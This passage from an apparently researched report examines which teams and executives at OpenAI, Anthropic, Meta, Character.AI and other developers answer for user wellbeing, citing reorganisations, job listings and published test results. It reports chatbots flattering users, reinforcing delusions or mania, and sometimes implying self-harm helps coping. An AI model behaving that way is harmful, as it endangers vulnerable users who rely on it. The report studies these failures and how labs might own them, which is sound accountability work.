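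In June 2025 Heidecke told staff what his team was doing to make ChatGPT safe for vulnerable users. Colleagues thanked him, and some described the experiences of relatives or friends and offered to help. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, Heidecke's team analysed the sample of conversations used for OpenAI's estimates of psychosis, mania and emotional attachment. By then, Safety Systems was defining the problem, measuring it and working on the model's answers.

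On the product side, Fidji Simo led this work. A former head of the Facebook app, she joined in August 2025 as chief executive of applications, in charge of almost everything outside research and computing infrastructure. Paoli (2025), in *OpenAI’s Fidji Simo says Meta’s team didn’t anticipate risks of AI products*, described her that November as heading the company's mental health initiative. She had overseen the introduction of parental controls for teenagers' accounts. Simo said new behaviours appeared every week as OpenAI launched features, and that some turned out to be new safety problems.

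An initiative led by Simo and a research programme led by Heidecke could work well together, since she controlled the product and he had the expertise. But OpenAI has not explained who would decide if the two disagreed, and pressure to grow could have caused such a disagreement. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling all staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The goals in an attached memo included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. The product team's growth target does not prove that anyone neglected safety, but no equivalent target for wellbeing has become public.

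### Departures and moves in late 2025

The Model Behavior team stopped being a separate team soon after it warned about flattery. TechCrunch reported in September 2025 that the team's roughly 14 researchers were joining post-training, and that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had told staff in August that he wanted their work closer to model development. The people who judged ChatGPT's tone now worked alongside people who could change it, and also worked for the team whose models they had been judging.

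In October, the month OpenAI published its estimates of users in distress, Vallone told colleagues that she would leave at the end of the year. A spokesperson confirmed her departure to WIRED (*A Research Leader Behind ChatGPT’s Mental Health Work Is Leaving OpenAI*) and said that OpenAI was looking for a replacement. Her team would report directly to Heidecke in the meantime. Vallone joined Anthropic, and OpenAI does not appear to have announced her successor.

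In October 2025, OpenAI also introduced a council of eight outside experts to advise it, ask questions and help define healthy interactions with AI (*Expert Council on Well-Being and AI*, 2025). The council can tell OpenAI that it is making a mistake, but OpenAI remains responsible for its own decisions, so the council is not an accountable owner.

### The head of preparedness

On 27 December 2025, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI was hiring a head of preparedness. Rogelberg (2025), in *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’ with a $550,000 salary*, reported that he listed AI's effect on users' mental health alongside cybersecurity among the problems that made the job necessary. When Altman described who should apply, he mentioned cybersecurity, biological capabilities and systems that can improve themselves, but not mental health. His statements left unclear whether the new head would be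 responsible for it.

OpenAI's formal listing for a *Head of Preparedness* was narrower than the post. OpenAI offered $555,000 a year plus equity to lead its work under the Preparedness Framework. The listing's examples of major risk areas were "cyber" and "bio", and its only mention of mental health was in the list of employee benefits.

| | Altman's post | Job listing |
|---|---|---|
| User mental health | Named as a harm, but absent from the description of who should apply | Absent from the duties |
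| Cybersecurity | Named | Named |
| Biological risks | Named | Named |
| Self-improving AI | Named | Not named |
| Authority | Not set out in the passages quoted in the press | Runs the strategy from start to finish and makes sure that test results inform launch decisions |

The job in the listing could still grow, because the new head was to refine the framework as new risks emerged. The head could, for example, have proposed adding delusions or emotional reliance.

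OpenAI recruited Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic for the job in February 2026. Altman said the role was to "prepare for and mitigate" severe risks, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. By August, Scandinaro was working on the implications of AI that recursively improves itself, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Nothing public suggests that he ever took charge of mental health. Altman may have mentioned the subject only because it was the AI harm most of his readers had heard about that year.

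The listing still shows how OpenAI defines an owner when it wants one. In it, OpenAI calls the head of preparedness the "directly responsible leader" for tests, threat models and safeguards, and connects the work to launches. OpenAI doesn't seem to have advertised an equivalent job for user wellbeing. Even a well-defined post can be unstable. OpenAI moved an earlier head, Aleksander Madry, to work on AI reasoning in 2024, and a later head left the job to work on healthcare.

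### The reorganisations of 2026

The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its head of product policy. According to the newspaper, OpenAI told her the reason was sexual discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called false. She had opposed the company's plan for an adult mode, but OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. The public evidence does not settle which account is right.

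Gizmodo reported that in the same month, OpenAI closed its mission alignment team and the team's leader, Josh Achiam, became chief futurist. Achiam resigned in July. There is no public sign that his team worked on users in distress, though it is sometimes counted among OpenAI's disbanded safety teams.

Simo's absence probably mattered more for user wellbeing. In April she began a medical leave that she expected to last several weeks, and other executives took over her responsibilities, according to an internal memo reported in Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026). OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman led the product teams while she was away and kept them when she stepped down in July for a part-time advisory role. OpenAI has not said whether he also took over the mental health initiative. In August, a source told Axios that Brockman wanted to build a leadership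 team that could overtake Anthropic in sales to businesses (*OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*, 2026).

Heidecke left in July too, after OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations. Zeff reported in WIRED, citing a staff memo, that the safety teams would now answer to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams before, became interim head of safety systems under Glaese. Stan noted that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put safety under a research leader.

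Chen told staff that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, so it had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". He also said that safety staff should be involved earlier and more directly in decisions about models, products and launches. This is a serious argument, because when a team sees a model only at the end of development, its colleagues have already made most of the choices that caused any faults it finds.

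Critics object that people whose job is to improve a model are poorly placed to stop it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit* argued in August that an independent safety team can act as a counterweight, and asked who would push back when the safest choice conflicted with a launch. The *Columbia* inquiry made a similar criticism of NASA's safety office. Jan Leike, who co-led an earlier OpenAI safety team, told the Financial Times that the company was ignoring safety in favour of shiny products. He had made much the same criticism when he resigned in 2024, so it is not specific to this merger.

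Both arguments are mainly about safety and research. For user wellbeing, the boundary between safety and product is harder. In 2025, safety researchers hesitated over how hard to press the product team for break reminders, and merging safety with research would not have resolved that. Chen's promise to involve safety staff earlier in product decisions could help if it gives them a right to be heard by Brockman's teams. OpenAI has not published anything showing whether it does.

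In August, OpenAI denied a Financial Times report that it had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided the team's work by subject among senior staff in existing teams. TNW had repeated the report without asking OpenAI for comment, which TNW later said was a mistake. On 18 August an OpenAI spokesperson told TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team", and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, "our head of safety". The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

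The two sides agree that a different person leads the work on each risk, but disagree about whether what remains is a team. TNW argued that specialists who sit with the engineers may act on warnings that a central team would only file, but that a central team gives everyone a single place to look when a model reaches a dangerous threshold. Either way, user wellbeing gained nothing, because none of the research leaders OpenAI described covers it. The spokesperson's wording leaves it unclear whether Jain's job is still temporary.

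Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics and reportedly OpenAI's only dedicated ethicist, left that month after less than a year. Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams, had left in July. There is little evidence that these departures were a protest or a purge. Simo was ill, and one anonymous source told Axios that the company was clearing out leaders who had underperformed. Whatever the reasons, the departures caused a practical difficulty, because Vallone's team had passed temporarily to Heidecke, who then left as well.

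The research continued without them. On 23 September, OpenAI released MentalHealthBench, a set of test conversations developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts (*Introducing MentalHealthBench*, 2026). It covers everyday stress and difficult relationships as well as emergencies, so it comes closer than the 2025 estimates to measuring less acute harms.

### Who now has wellbeing in their title

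Of the people at OpenAI whose titles mention wellbeing, Dr Sara Johansen has the broadest title. *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI*, which OpenAI posted on 6 August 2026, calls her the company's head of mental health and well-being product policy. The post is about young users, but her title is not limited to them. "Product policy" suggests that she writes rules and advises on features. OpenAI has not said whether she can delay a launch or change how a model is trained.

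The company has named more people in roles covering children and teenagers. Semafor's *AI companies move to protect teens* (July 2026) quoted Lauren Jonas as head of youth well-being. Her work also includes family products and partnerships with outside organisations, according to *Lauren Jonas*, a profile from the Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI). FOSI's page *Dr. Allison Fine Mishkin* describes her as OpenAI's head of child development, who leads youth policy. People Matters reported that John Buckley, previously at the LEGO Group, had joined OpenAI's product policy team to lead child safety policy and support work on youth wellbeing.

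A product team supports the people who hold these titles. According to the job listing *Software Engineer, Youth Well-Being*, the team is in OpenAI's "Integrity pillar" and the engineer helps define measures of safety and wellbeing. A second listing, *Product Manager, Youth*, which mentions GPT-5.6 and so dates from July 2026 or later, credits the team with age prediction, parental controls and access to crisis support. The team's engineers can change the product themselves, which Krueger could not do in 2020.

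It is less clear who is responsible for adults. Many of the people in the New York Times investigation who lost touch with reality were adults, including an accountant, a corporate recruiter and a young mother. Parental controls would not have helped them. The nearest equivalents for adults are in Safety Systems. OpenAI's *Software Engineer, Safety Engineering* is an undated listing for someone to build internal tools that help staff find and fix safety problems, with a focus on mental health and other protections for vulnerable users. According to OpenAI's *Researcher, Trustworthy AI*, another team in the division studies the effects of treating AI as human. That subject is close to emotional reliance, but no current job title or listing found so far mentions emotional reliance itself.

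Trust and safety staff also do part of the work. OpenAI's job listing for a *Program Manager, Critical Harm Operations* describes a group that builds review standards and escalation paths for "Frontier Risk and Material Harm". It is unclear from the listing whether a user's worsening delusion counts as material harm.

The table lists the last publicly known holder of each task as of early December 2026. "Unknown" means no name is public, though OpenAI may well have assigned some of these tasks internally.

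| Task | Last known holder | Date | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering for user wellbeing across all teams | **Unknown** | – | – |
| Leading the company's mental health initiative | Fidji Simo, who stepped down in July 2026; successor **unknown** | November 2025 | Press article based on an interview |
| Mental health and wellbeing rules for products | Sara Johansen | August 2026 | Company post |
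| Deciding how models answer users in distress | Model policy team; leader **unknown** since Andrea Vallone left | Undated | Job listing |
| Research on emotional reliance | Andrea Vallone, who left at the end of 2025; successor **unknown** | 2025 | Press report |
| Estimating how many users show signs of distress | Johannes Heidecke's team; he left in July 2026 and the current lead is **unknown** | October 2025 | Company post and press interviews |
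| ChatGPT's tone and personality | Post-training, including the former Model Behavior team | September 2025 | Press report of a leaked memo |
| Safety Systems as a whole | Saachi Jain, under Mia Glaese | August 2026 | Company statement and leaked memo |
| Product teams | Greg Brockman | July 2026 | Press report |
| Youth wellbeing and family products | Lauren Jonas | July 2026 | Press interview |
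| Youth policy | Allison Fine Mishkin | Undated | Profile on a partner's site |
| Child safety policy | John Buckley | Undated | Trade press |
| Catastrophic risks | Separate research leaders, reporting to Saachi Jain | August 2026 | Company statement |

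## Who holds the work at Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers

In a post of 18 December 2025, Anthropic named Safeguards, its trust and safety team, as the team that leads its work on users in distress. OpenAI does not appear to have named an equivalent team. The evidence on other developers is thinner. It comes mainly from a leaked rulebook in Meta's case, and from interviews Character.AI's chief executive gave about a single decision.

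### Anthropic's Safeguards team

According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company's Safeguards team includes specialists in policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering. The team writes the Usage Policy, tests models before release, runs automated detectors and investigates abuse. It also uses a framework that sorts harm into five categories: physical, psychological, economic, societal and individual autonomy. The team's work has included psychological harm since at least August 2025, although Anthropic's post introduced the team mainly as a defence against misuse.

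The December post describes what Anthropic does for users at risk of suicide or self-harm. On claude.ai, its consumer service, a small AI model called a classifier scans conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts, including in fiction. If it finds any, a banner offers the user a chat with a trained professional, a helpline or other local services. ThroughLine, which maintains a network of helplines in more than 170 countries, supplies these contacts. The International Association for Suicide Prevention is gathering advice for Anthropic from clinicians, researchers and people who have had suicidal thoughts.

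Other measures change how Claude answers. Anthropic puts guidance on sensitive conversations in the system prompt, the instructions Claude receives before a conversation starts. It also rewards good answers during training. It decides what counts as good based on human preferences and its ideas about Claude's character, with advice from in-house experts.

Anthropic's fine-tuning teams, not Safeguards, run its post-training. When Safeguards' tests turn up harmful answers, its staff can work with those teams to change how training scores answers or to adjust the system prompt. Anthropic describes Safeguards' role in training as "influencing" it. Neither post explains what happens if the fine-tuning teams disagree with a change Safeguards wants.

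Anthropic's most relevant job title is head of user well-being policy, held by Ryn Linthicum. Linthicum's team covers child safety, mental health, human trafficking and adult content, according to ASU+GSV Summit's *Ryn Linthicum*, an undated speaker profile. Linthicum has a master's degree in clinical psychology and previously led TikTok's global policy team for mental health. The team is probably part of Safeguards, which writes Anthropic's usage rules, but the profile does not confirm this.

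Linthicum's title is broader than the job described in the profile. The profile says the work is meant to prevent harmful misuse, which fits trafficking better than it fits a lonely person talking to Claude every night. Mental health could include delusions and emotional reliance, but the profile mentions neither. It also gives no sign that Linthicum can delay a launch or order a change in training.

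Safeguards also handles cases after release. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since 12 November, the team monitors for violations, and Anthropic may warn users or limit, suspend or end their access. Anthropic's *Safeguards*, a section of its help pages, lists crisis helpline support alongside warnings, appeals and police requests, so the same team deals with people who have broken the rules and people who need help.

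Anthropic also requires claude.ai users to confirm that they are at least 18. If someone mentions being younger, a classifier flags the conversation for review, and Anthropic disables accounts that it confirms belong to minors. In December 2025, the company was developing another classifier to detect less obvious signs that a user is underage.

### What Anthropic's tests found

Anthropic tested how its models respond to suicide and self-harm using single messages, longer conversations, and real conversations already under way. Users had shared the real conversations through a feedback button, and the replies in them came from older Claude models that had sometimes answered badly. The new model had to continue as if those replies were its own, which makes it harder to change course. The table gives the share of appropriate responses that Anthropic reported in December 2025 for models tested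 without a system prompt.

| Test | Opus 4.1 (older) | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages with a clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Longer conversations | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Taking over a real conversation | 36% | 73% | 91% |

The older model did almost as well as its successors on single messages but much worse in the longer tests, so a lab that relied on single messages would have missed most of the problem. Anthropic wrote the first two tests and decided what counted as appropriate in all three, so the scores are better for comparing its models than for estimating how often real users get a bad answer.

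The results for sycophancy were more mixed. In one test, a Claude model played a user over dozens of exchanges and another model graded the replies. The three newest models scored 70% to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 for both flattery and encouraging delusions. But when they continued older conversations in which Claude may have been sycophantic, Opus 4.5 corrected course only 10% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and the smaller Haiku 4.5 37%. Anthropic did not select the conversations for bad replies, so some may have needed little correction.

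Anthropic attributed the low scores to a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. It had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, found that this could feel excessive, and reduced the tendency in Opus 4.5. Somebody at Anthropic therefore decided how warm the company's most capable model at the time should be, knowing that a warmer model might be slower to correct a user. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the downside of that decision, but it did not name the person or team responsible.

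The 2026 results show how much the models' responses depend on the system prompt. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1, released in September, reports how often several models responded appropriately throughout longer conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic tested them on claude.ai and through the API, which developers use to build Claude into their own products.

| Model | API, no system prompt | claude.ai |
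|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 58% (± 14) | 100% |
| Sonnet 5 | 63% (± 10) | 90% (± 6) |
| Opus 5 | 69% (± 9) | 90% (± 9) |
| Fable 5.1 | 60% (± 14) | 94% (± 7) |

The API scores are all lower than the 86% that Opus 4.5 scored in 2025, also without a system prompt. The newer models aren't necessarily worse, because Anthropic regularly updates its tests. For example, Fable 5's score on claude.ai is 100% in this system card but 96% in an earlier model summary on Anthropic's Transparency Hub (Anthropic, 2026). To judge whether Safeguards is doing its job, an outsider would need at least one test that stays the same from year to year.

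Anthropic's policy experts also read the conversations. They found that Fable 5.1 was more likely than its predecessor to ask users directly about suicidal thoughts, but that it sometimes implied self-harm was a useful way of coping and could reinforce a user's fear of seeking help. Anthropic partly fixed these faults before launch by adding instructions to the claude.ai system prompt.

Anthropic had done something similar three months earlier, when it reported in the June system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that some responses about suicide and self-harm had got worse. Changes to the system prompt largely dealt with the problem on claude.ai, and Anthropic planned to address it in training for later models. Without a system prompt, the next version of the model scored 60%, compared with 54% for Mythos 5, a difference well within the margin of error. Developers can change a prompt quickly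 before a launch, but a fix in training has to wait for another model and compete with other goals for that model.

### Work by other Anthropic teams

Anthropic tests for delusions separately from suicide. Its summary for Sonnet 5 put suicide and eating disorders under mental health, but put sycophancy towards "users who appear dangerously delusional" under misleading the user, along with deception and false claims of finished work. For Fable 5.1, it listed sycophancy among the alignment evaluations, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Safeguards and alignment researchers therefore seem to divide responsibility for measuring user wellbeing harms, although Anthropic does not say in these summaries who ran each test.

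It makes sense to study delusions this way because a model that agrees with a user's false belief may have the same fault as one that praises bad code, and the same training might reduce both. But the training can have side effects. Sonnet 5 was less sycophantic than its predecessor but more often dismissive or discouraging, and Anthropic thought the two changes might be linked. A discouraging answer that would only annoy a programmer could harm someone who is depressed.

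Andrea Vallone, who had led OpenAI's research on users in distress, joined Anthropic's alignment team in January 2026. She reports to Jan Leike, according to The Decoder. Her move gave the alignment team a specialist in emotional reliance, but Safeguards still leads on these conversations. Anthropic does not appear to have explained how the two teams divide the subject, or whether Vallone still works on it.

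A third team, Societal Impacts, studies how Claude affects people's wellbeing, reasoning and relationships. According to Anthropic's *Societal Impacts*, the team uses its findings to improve Claude's behaviour, tests and products. Its latest study, Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), found that the wellbeing of about 2,000 Claude users tended to be more closely linked to how they approached AI than to how much they used it. The earlier study by OpenAI and MIT did find a link with heavy use, but it covered different people and a different product, and neither result proves a cause. If Anthropic's finding holds up, limiting people's hours would be a crude remedy, and Safeguards would need to look for compulsive or unhappy use instead.

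Anthropic also has two sets of rules. The Usage Policy governs what people may do with Claude, while *Claude's Constitution* sets out how Claude should behave. Anthropic uses the constitution in training and calls it the "final authority" on its vision for Claude. Asking Claude for company breaks no usage rule, so the constitution governs how warmly Claude should reply. Whoever can change that document may therefore have more influence over emotional reliance than the team that enforces the Usage Policy.

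### Meta's chatbot standards

In August 2025, Reuters revealed an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Its more than 200 pages defined which answers staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's chatbots. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the document, according to the Reuters report published by Global News as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*.

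Meta's standards allowed its chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children and to comment on a child's attractiveness, but prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They also allowed chatbots to produce false information if it was labelled as untrue. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages that allowed flirting and romantic roleplay with children after Reuters asked about it.

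A Meta spokesman, Andy Stone, called those passages "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". He said Meta's other rules already prohibited sexualised roleplay between adults and minors, but admitted that the company had not enforced its rules consistently. Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters had questioned, and it declined to share the new version. In a letter to the company, Senator Markey's office said it was inexplicable that the rule on children had been included, given who had approved it, and criticised Meta for leaving it in place until Reuters exposed it.

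The approvals are a good example of the problem of many hands. Each department may have checked the standards for its own purposes without asking whether they were good for a child, or some may have noticed the passages and accepted them. Reuters does not describe what each department checked. Meta blamed an error but did not publicly identify anyone whose job was to catch it.

The document's purpose may also have contributed. It defined acceptable answers, which did not have to be "ideal or even preferable". Social media companies need a minimum standard like this for what their users post. Evelyn Douek, who studies how technology companies regulate speech, told Reuters that allowing a user to post troubling material differs from producing it. When the company's own chatbot writes the answer, someone also has to decide what a good answer would be.

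These events date from August 2025, and Meta may since have changed both its rules and the people responsible for them.

### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors

Character.AI runs an app where people talk to custom AI characters, often as companions. On 29 October 2025, while facing lawsuits over the deaths of teenagers, it announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended chats by 25 November. Fortune (2025) reported that until then the company would limit minors to two hours of chat a day at first, and later to less. The company also introduced a system to estimate users' ages. Adults mistaken for minors can prove their age through an outside verification company, according to *Character ai under 18 chat ban*.

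Karandeep Anand, Character.AI's chief executive, explained the decision to end its chatbot experience for kids in several interviews. He had taken over only that June, according to Futurism's *Scratch That*. In BusinessGhana's *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids*, he attributed the decision to the whole company, saying "we've decided as Character.AI". It would be reasonable to hold him responsible for such a large change to the product, but the interviews do not show who first proposed it or whether anyone at the company objected.

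Anand presented the ban as a precaution. He said the company would eventually have made the change anyway, and that nobody yet knew what long, open-ended chats do to people. "We don't know whether they're good or bad," he said in Deccan Herald's report. Character.AI's announcement mentioned news reports and questions from regulators but, as Futurism noted, cited no internal safety research. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a team at the company had studied these chats and recommended a ban.

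Character.AI said it would set up an AI safety lab. *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users* reports that the company had about 20 million monthly users, fewer than 10% of whom reported being under 18. Based on these self-reported ages, the ban applied to fewer than two million people, though Anand admitted that the company would not know the real number until it began using its age detection. More than 90% of users could keep chatting as before, and the interviews do not identify anyone responsible for their wellbeing.

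### Google, Microsoft and SpaceXAI

It is not yet clear which teams at Google, Microsoft and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) write the rules on user wellbeing, run the tests and handle serious cases. All three companies may have such teams and may have described them publicly. Google DeepMind's threshold for harmful manipulation does not show who looks after a user in distress.

Transluce, an outside nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published test results on 31 August 2026 for 77 model versions, including some from Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI. Microsoft and Character.AI are not among the developers it lists. Transluce simulated 157 users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and ran more than 50,000 conversations between them and the models. It then used automated judges to check the conversations for 14 kinds of behaviour, which it had defined with more than 30 clinical experts.

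Older models, including Google's Gemini 2.5, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Opus 4, reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of the simulated conversations. The newest models did so in about 2% to 36%. Many of the simulated users were deliberately difficult cases, so these are not rates for ordinary use. But models from several companies improved, and the wide range among the new ones suggests that developers' choices still make a big difference.

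The remaining faults often came from helpfulness. Fried and Mills (2026) reported in *AI safety gaps* that most models were too willing to help with farewell notes or creative writing about suicide, even when the user was clearly distressed. A team that only writes mental health rules might struggle to fix this, because the model treats the request as an ordinary writing task. The people who train models to complete tasks would have to help.

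OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access to compare their consumer apps with their APIs. Apart from the banners offering help, the apps were not generally safer. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that its system prompt greatly improved Claude's answers. The two tests graded different behaviours, and Transluce's conclusion covers several companies, so both findings could be right. But Anthropic's results come from its own test, and the disagreement is a good reason for outsiders to keep checking how much a system prompt helps.

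Google DeepMind also signed a legal agreement with Transluce for the work, so someone there evidently had the authority to let outsiders test its models on mental health. That person may not be responsible for fixing the problems the tests find.

### The companies compared

The table shows who is publicly known to do each job. A dash means the answer has not yet been established, so the company may still have such a team and may have published information about it.

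| Company | Leads on user wellbeing | Sets the rules | Tests models | Handles cases | Date of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Safeguards, for conversations involving emotional support | Safeguards for usage; Ryn Linthicum's team for mental health policy; a separate constitution for Claude's behaviour | Safeguards; delusions and sycophancy partly under alignment | Safeguards | August 2025 to November 2026; Linthicum's profile is undated |
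| Meta | – | Legal, public policy and engineering staff approved the chatbot standards | – | – | August 2025 |
| Character.AI | – | Karandeep Anand announced the ban for minors on the company's behalf | Safety lab planned | – | October 2025 |
| Google | – | – | Google DeepMind gave Transluce access for an outside test | – | August 2026 |
| Microsoft | – | – | – | – | – |
| SpaceXAI | – | – | Transluce tested its models | – | August 2026 |

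Anthropic has the clearest arrangement of the six developers, but it also publishes more about itself than most companies do. A company that publishes little might still have given one person full responsibility. Anthropic's arrangement is also less complete than it looks, because the company has named a team to lead the work but no individual who must answer for the outcome.

Protecting users also costs some companies more than others. Anthropic describes Fable 5.1 as a leading model for coding and knowledge work. If Claude sends a distressed user to a helpline, or Safeguards closes a teenager's account, the company probably loses little revenue. The risk is that few people there will notice a problem that affects a small share of conversations, because it won't show up in the measures that matter most to programmers.

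Character.AI sells the conversations that might harm its users. Users pay about $8 a month or more to talk to their companions, and Anand acknowledged that they spent a much smaller share of their time on the features that teenagers could still use. Any serious limit on emotional reliance would affect the company's main source of income, so a policy manager probably could not impose one without the chief executive's support.

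A lab that mainly serves programmers can still end up powering companion apps through its customers. Anthropic's crisis banner and the claude.ai system prompt protect people who use claude.ai, but another company can build a companion app on the API. Anthropic's Usage Policy includes guidelines for consumer chatbots and products for minors, and it encourages developers to add similar safeguards for users who may be in distress. Without such safeguards, users may get results closer to the 60% in Anthropic's test than the 94%. OpenAI faced a similar problem with Replika in 2020.

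## Choosing an accountable owner

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has publicly named one person accountable for user wellbeing. A lab that wants to appoint one must decide where in the company that person should sit, and every obvious place has a serious drawback.

### What earlier ethics staff could and couldn't do

Technology companies faced much the same decision in the late 2010s, when they began hiring people to reduce harm from their products. For *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed 17 people who did this work at companies with more than 1,000 employees. In industry jargon, someone who "owns" a project oversees it across departments but doesn't do all the work. The interviewees struggled to say where ethics belonged, because it was close to legal, safety, content moderation, policy, research and product design. It was often unclear whether the owner should report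 to a technical executive or to someone who dealt more with the outside world, such as the chief executive.

For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people, most of them in the United States, at 19 organisations. Eleven did responsible AI work as volunteers outside their official jobs, and 14 did it alone. One recalled that new problems raised the question "Whose job is this?" Interviewees most often described organisations that acted only under outside pressure, such as bad press or regulation.

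Having official ethics staff did not solve the problem. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) drew on 25 interviews, mostly with ethics staff. Colleagues were usually friendly to them, but product managers controlled the time and money and resisted changes that might delay a launch. One interviewee had interned at a large company that made its money from engagement. His team tried to prove that the company would lose more by leaving its product alone than by slowing users down, but he never saw strong enough evidence. He also had three bosses in three months, so he couldn't find out what earlier staff had tried.

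*Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024), based on 2023 interviews with 26 people at eight companies, found that ethics staff had much more control over measuring problems than over fixing them. At one company with well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, an applied scientist got the message before a major launch that "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." Many interviewees thought their job was to provide information and that product managers should make the final decision, so a lab can't assume that its current employees want to be owners.

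The most recent evidence is a little more encouraging. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published up to August 2025 and found more specialist jobs, routine testing and review committees than in earlier years. But more than 120 of the studies reported that companies often gave responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development.

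Most of this research is about fairness, privacy and explaining a model's decisions, not users in distress. Interviews with ethics staff give only their side of arguments with product teams, and just two of the 161 studies included controlled experiments. The research is therefore good evidence of how these jobs go wrong, but it can't show which reporting line works best.

### Five places to put the owner

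An owner of user wellbeing needs influence over training, because training is where a lab can most change how a model answers. They need access to conversation data to find harm that users don't report, and enough clinical knowledge to recognise it. They also need independence from growth targets, since reducing emotional reliance may reduce use, and authority to delay a launch. At a workshop run by Rakova and colleagues, several groups wanted people at many levels to be able to veto AI systems without being overruled.

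**Frontier safety or alignment teams** already test models before release and are used to giving executives bad news. Alignment researchers also study faults in model behaviour, such as encouraging a delusion. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI makes harmful manipulation one of four risks that companies must manage by default (*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI). However, a frontier safety team's power over launches normally covers only the risks in its framework. Its staff may know a great deal about biological weapons but very little about mania, and they work mainly with tests rather than users' conversations.

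The **trust and safety** team sees what happens after release and already handles urgent cases. Its work can extend from abuse to distress, as Anthropic's Safeguards team shows. But wellbeing would have to compete with older priorities. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (2026) covers five areas that the field's literature treats as top priorities: child safety, election integrity, hate and harassment, scams, and violent extremism. A lonely adult who breaks no rules falls outside all of them. Trust and safety staff also usually have to ask another team for changes in training.

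**Product or model behaviour.** The product team can add a break reminder or change what the chatbot remembers, and the model behaviour team decides how warm it should be. Both can treat users' reliance on the chatbot as a product defect, a framing that has worked before. One interviewee told Ali and colleagues that she hardly ever said "ethics" or "fairness" to product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. But Ahlawat and colleagues found that concerns that fitted neither regulation nor product quality rarely got priority.

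A **separate wellbeing unit with clinicians** would have the most relevant knowledge and no growth target. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on its October 2025 update and reported 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards. It has since reported working with more than 260. Outside advisers can help improve a model, but they can't answer for the company's decisions. An in-house unit could, but it might have no decisions of its own to make. One of Ahlawat's interviewees had belonged to an ethics team with its own managers, engineers and designers but no product, so the team had to look for products to work on.

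A separate unit is also easy to close. OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in 2023, promising it 20% of the company's computing power, and dissolved it in May 2024 after both leaders left. The company's AGI Readiness team ended that October when its leader resigned, according to The Next Web.

A lab can leave wellbeing work spread across several teams and make one named senior executive accountable for it, since that executive can order the teams to cooperate. Paoli reported that Fidji Simo's first task at OpenAI was to address mental health concerns. The weakness is that such an executive usually has to increase use and revenue too. The arrangement can also depend on one person, as it seems to have done with Simo.

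The table compares the options. The ratings are rough judgements about a typical large lab, and a particular company could differ.

| Option | Influence over training | Access to conversations | Clinical knowledge | Independence from growth | Authority to delay a launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety or alignment | Partial for frontier safety, strong for alignment | Partial | Weak | Strong | Strong, but only for catastrophic risks |
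| Trust and safety | Partial | Strong | Partial | Partial | Weak |
| Product or model behaviour | Partial for product, strong for model behaviour | Strong | Weak | Weak | Strong for product, weak for model behaviour |
| Separate wellbeing unit | Weak | Partial | Strong | Strong | Weak |
| One named executive | Strong | Strong | Partial | Weak | Strong |

No option passes every test because the people with power over training and launches are mostly those whose job is to release models. Staff tend to be independent of growth because they don't run the product. A lab can fill some gaps within months by hiring clinicians or granting access to data, but it can only give someone authority over launches by taking some away from someone else.

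For a lab with a large consumer chatbot, a named executive is probably the best owner. That person should outrank the heads of both product and post-training, and their pay should not depend on how much people use the chatbot. A lab that mainly serves programmers might do well enough with its head of trust and safety as the owner, if the chief executive backs them. At a company that sells AI companions, such as Character.AI, the owner probably has to be the chief executive.

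### Three lines of defence

A lab can make up for the executive's lack of independence by having other people check their work. Banks and many other companies do this with a model called the three lines of defence. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) explains how AI companies could use it.

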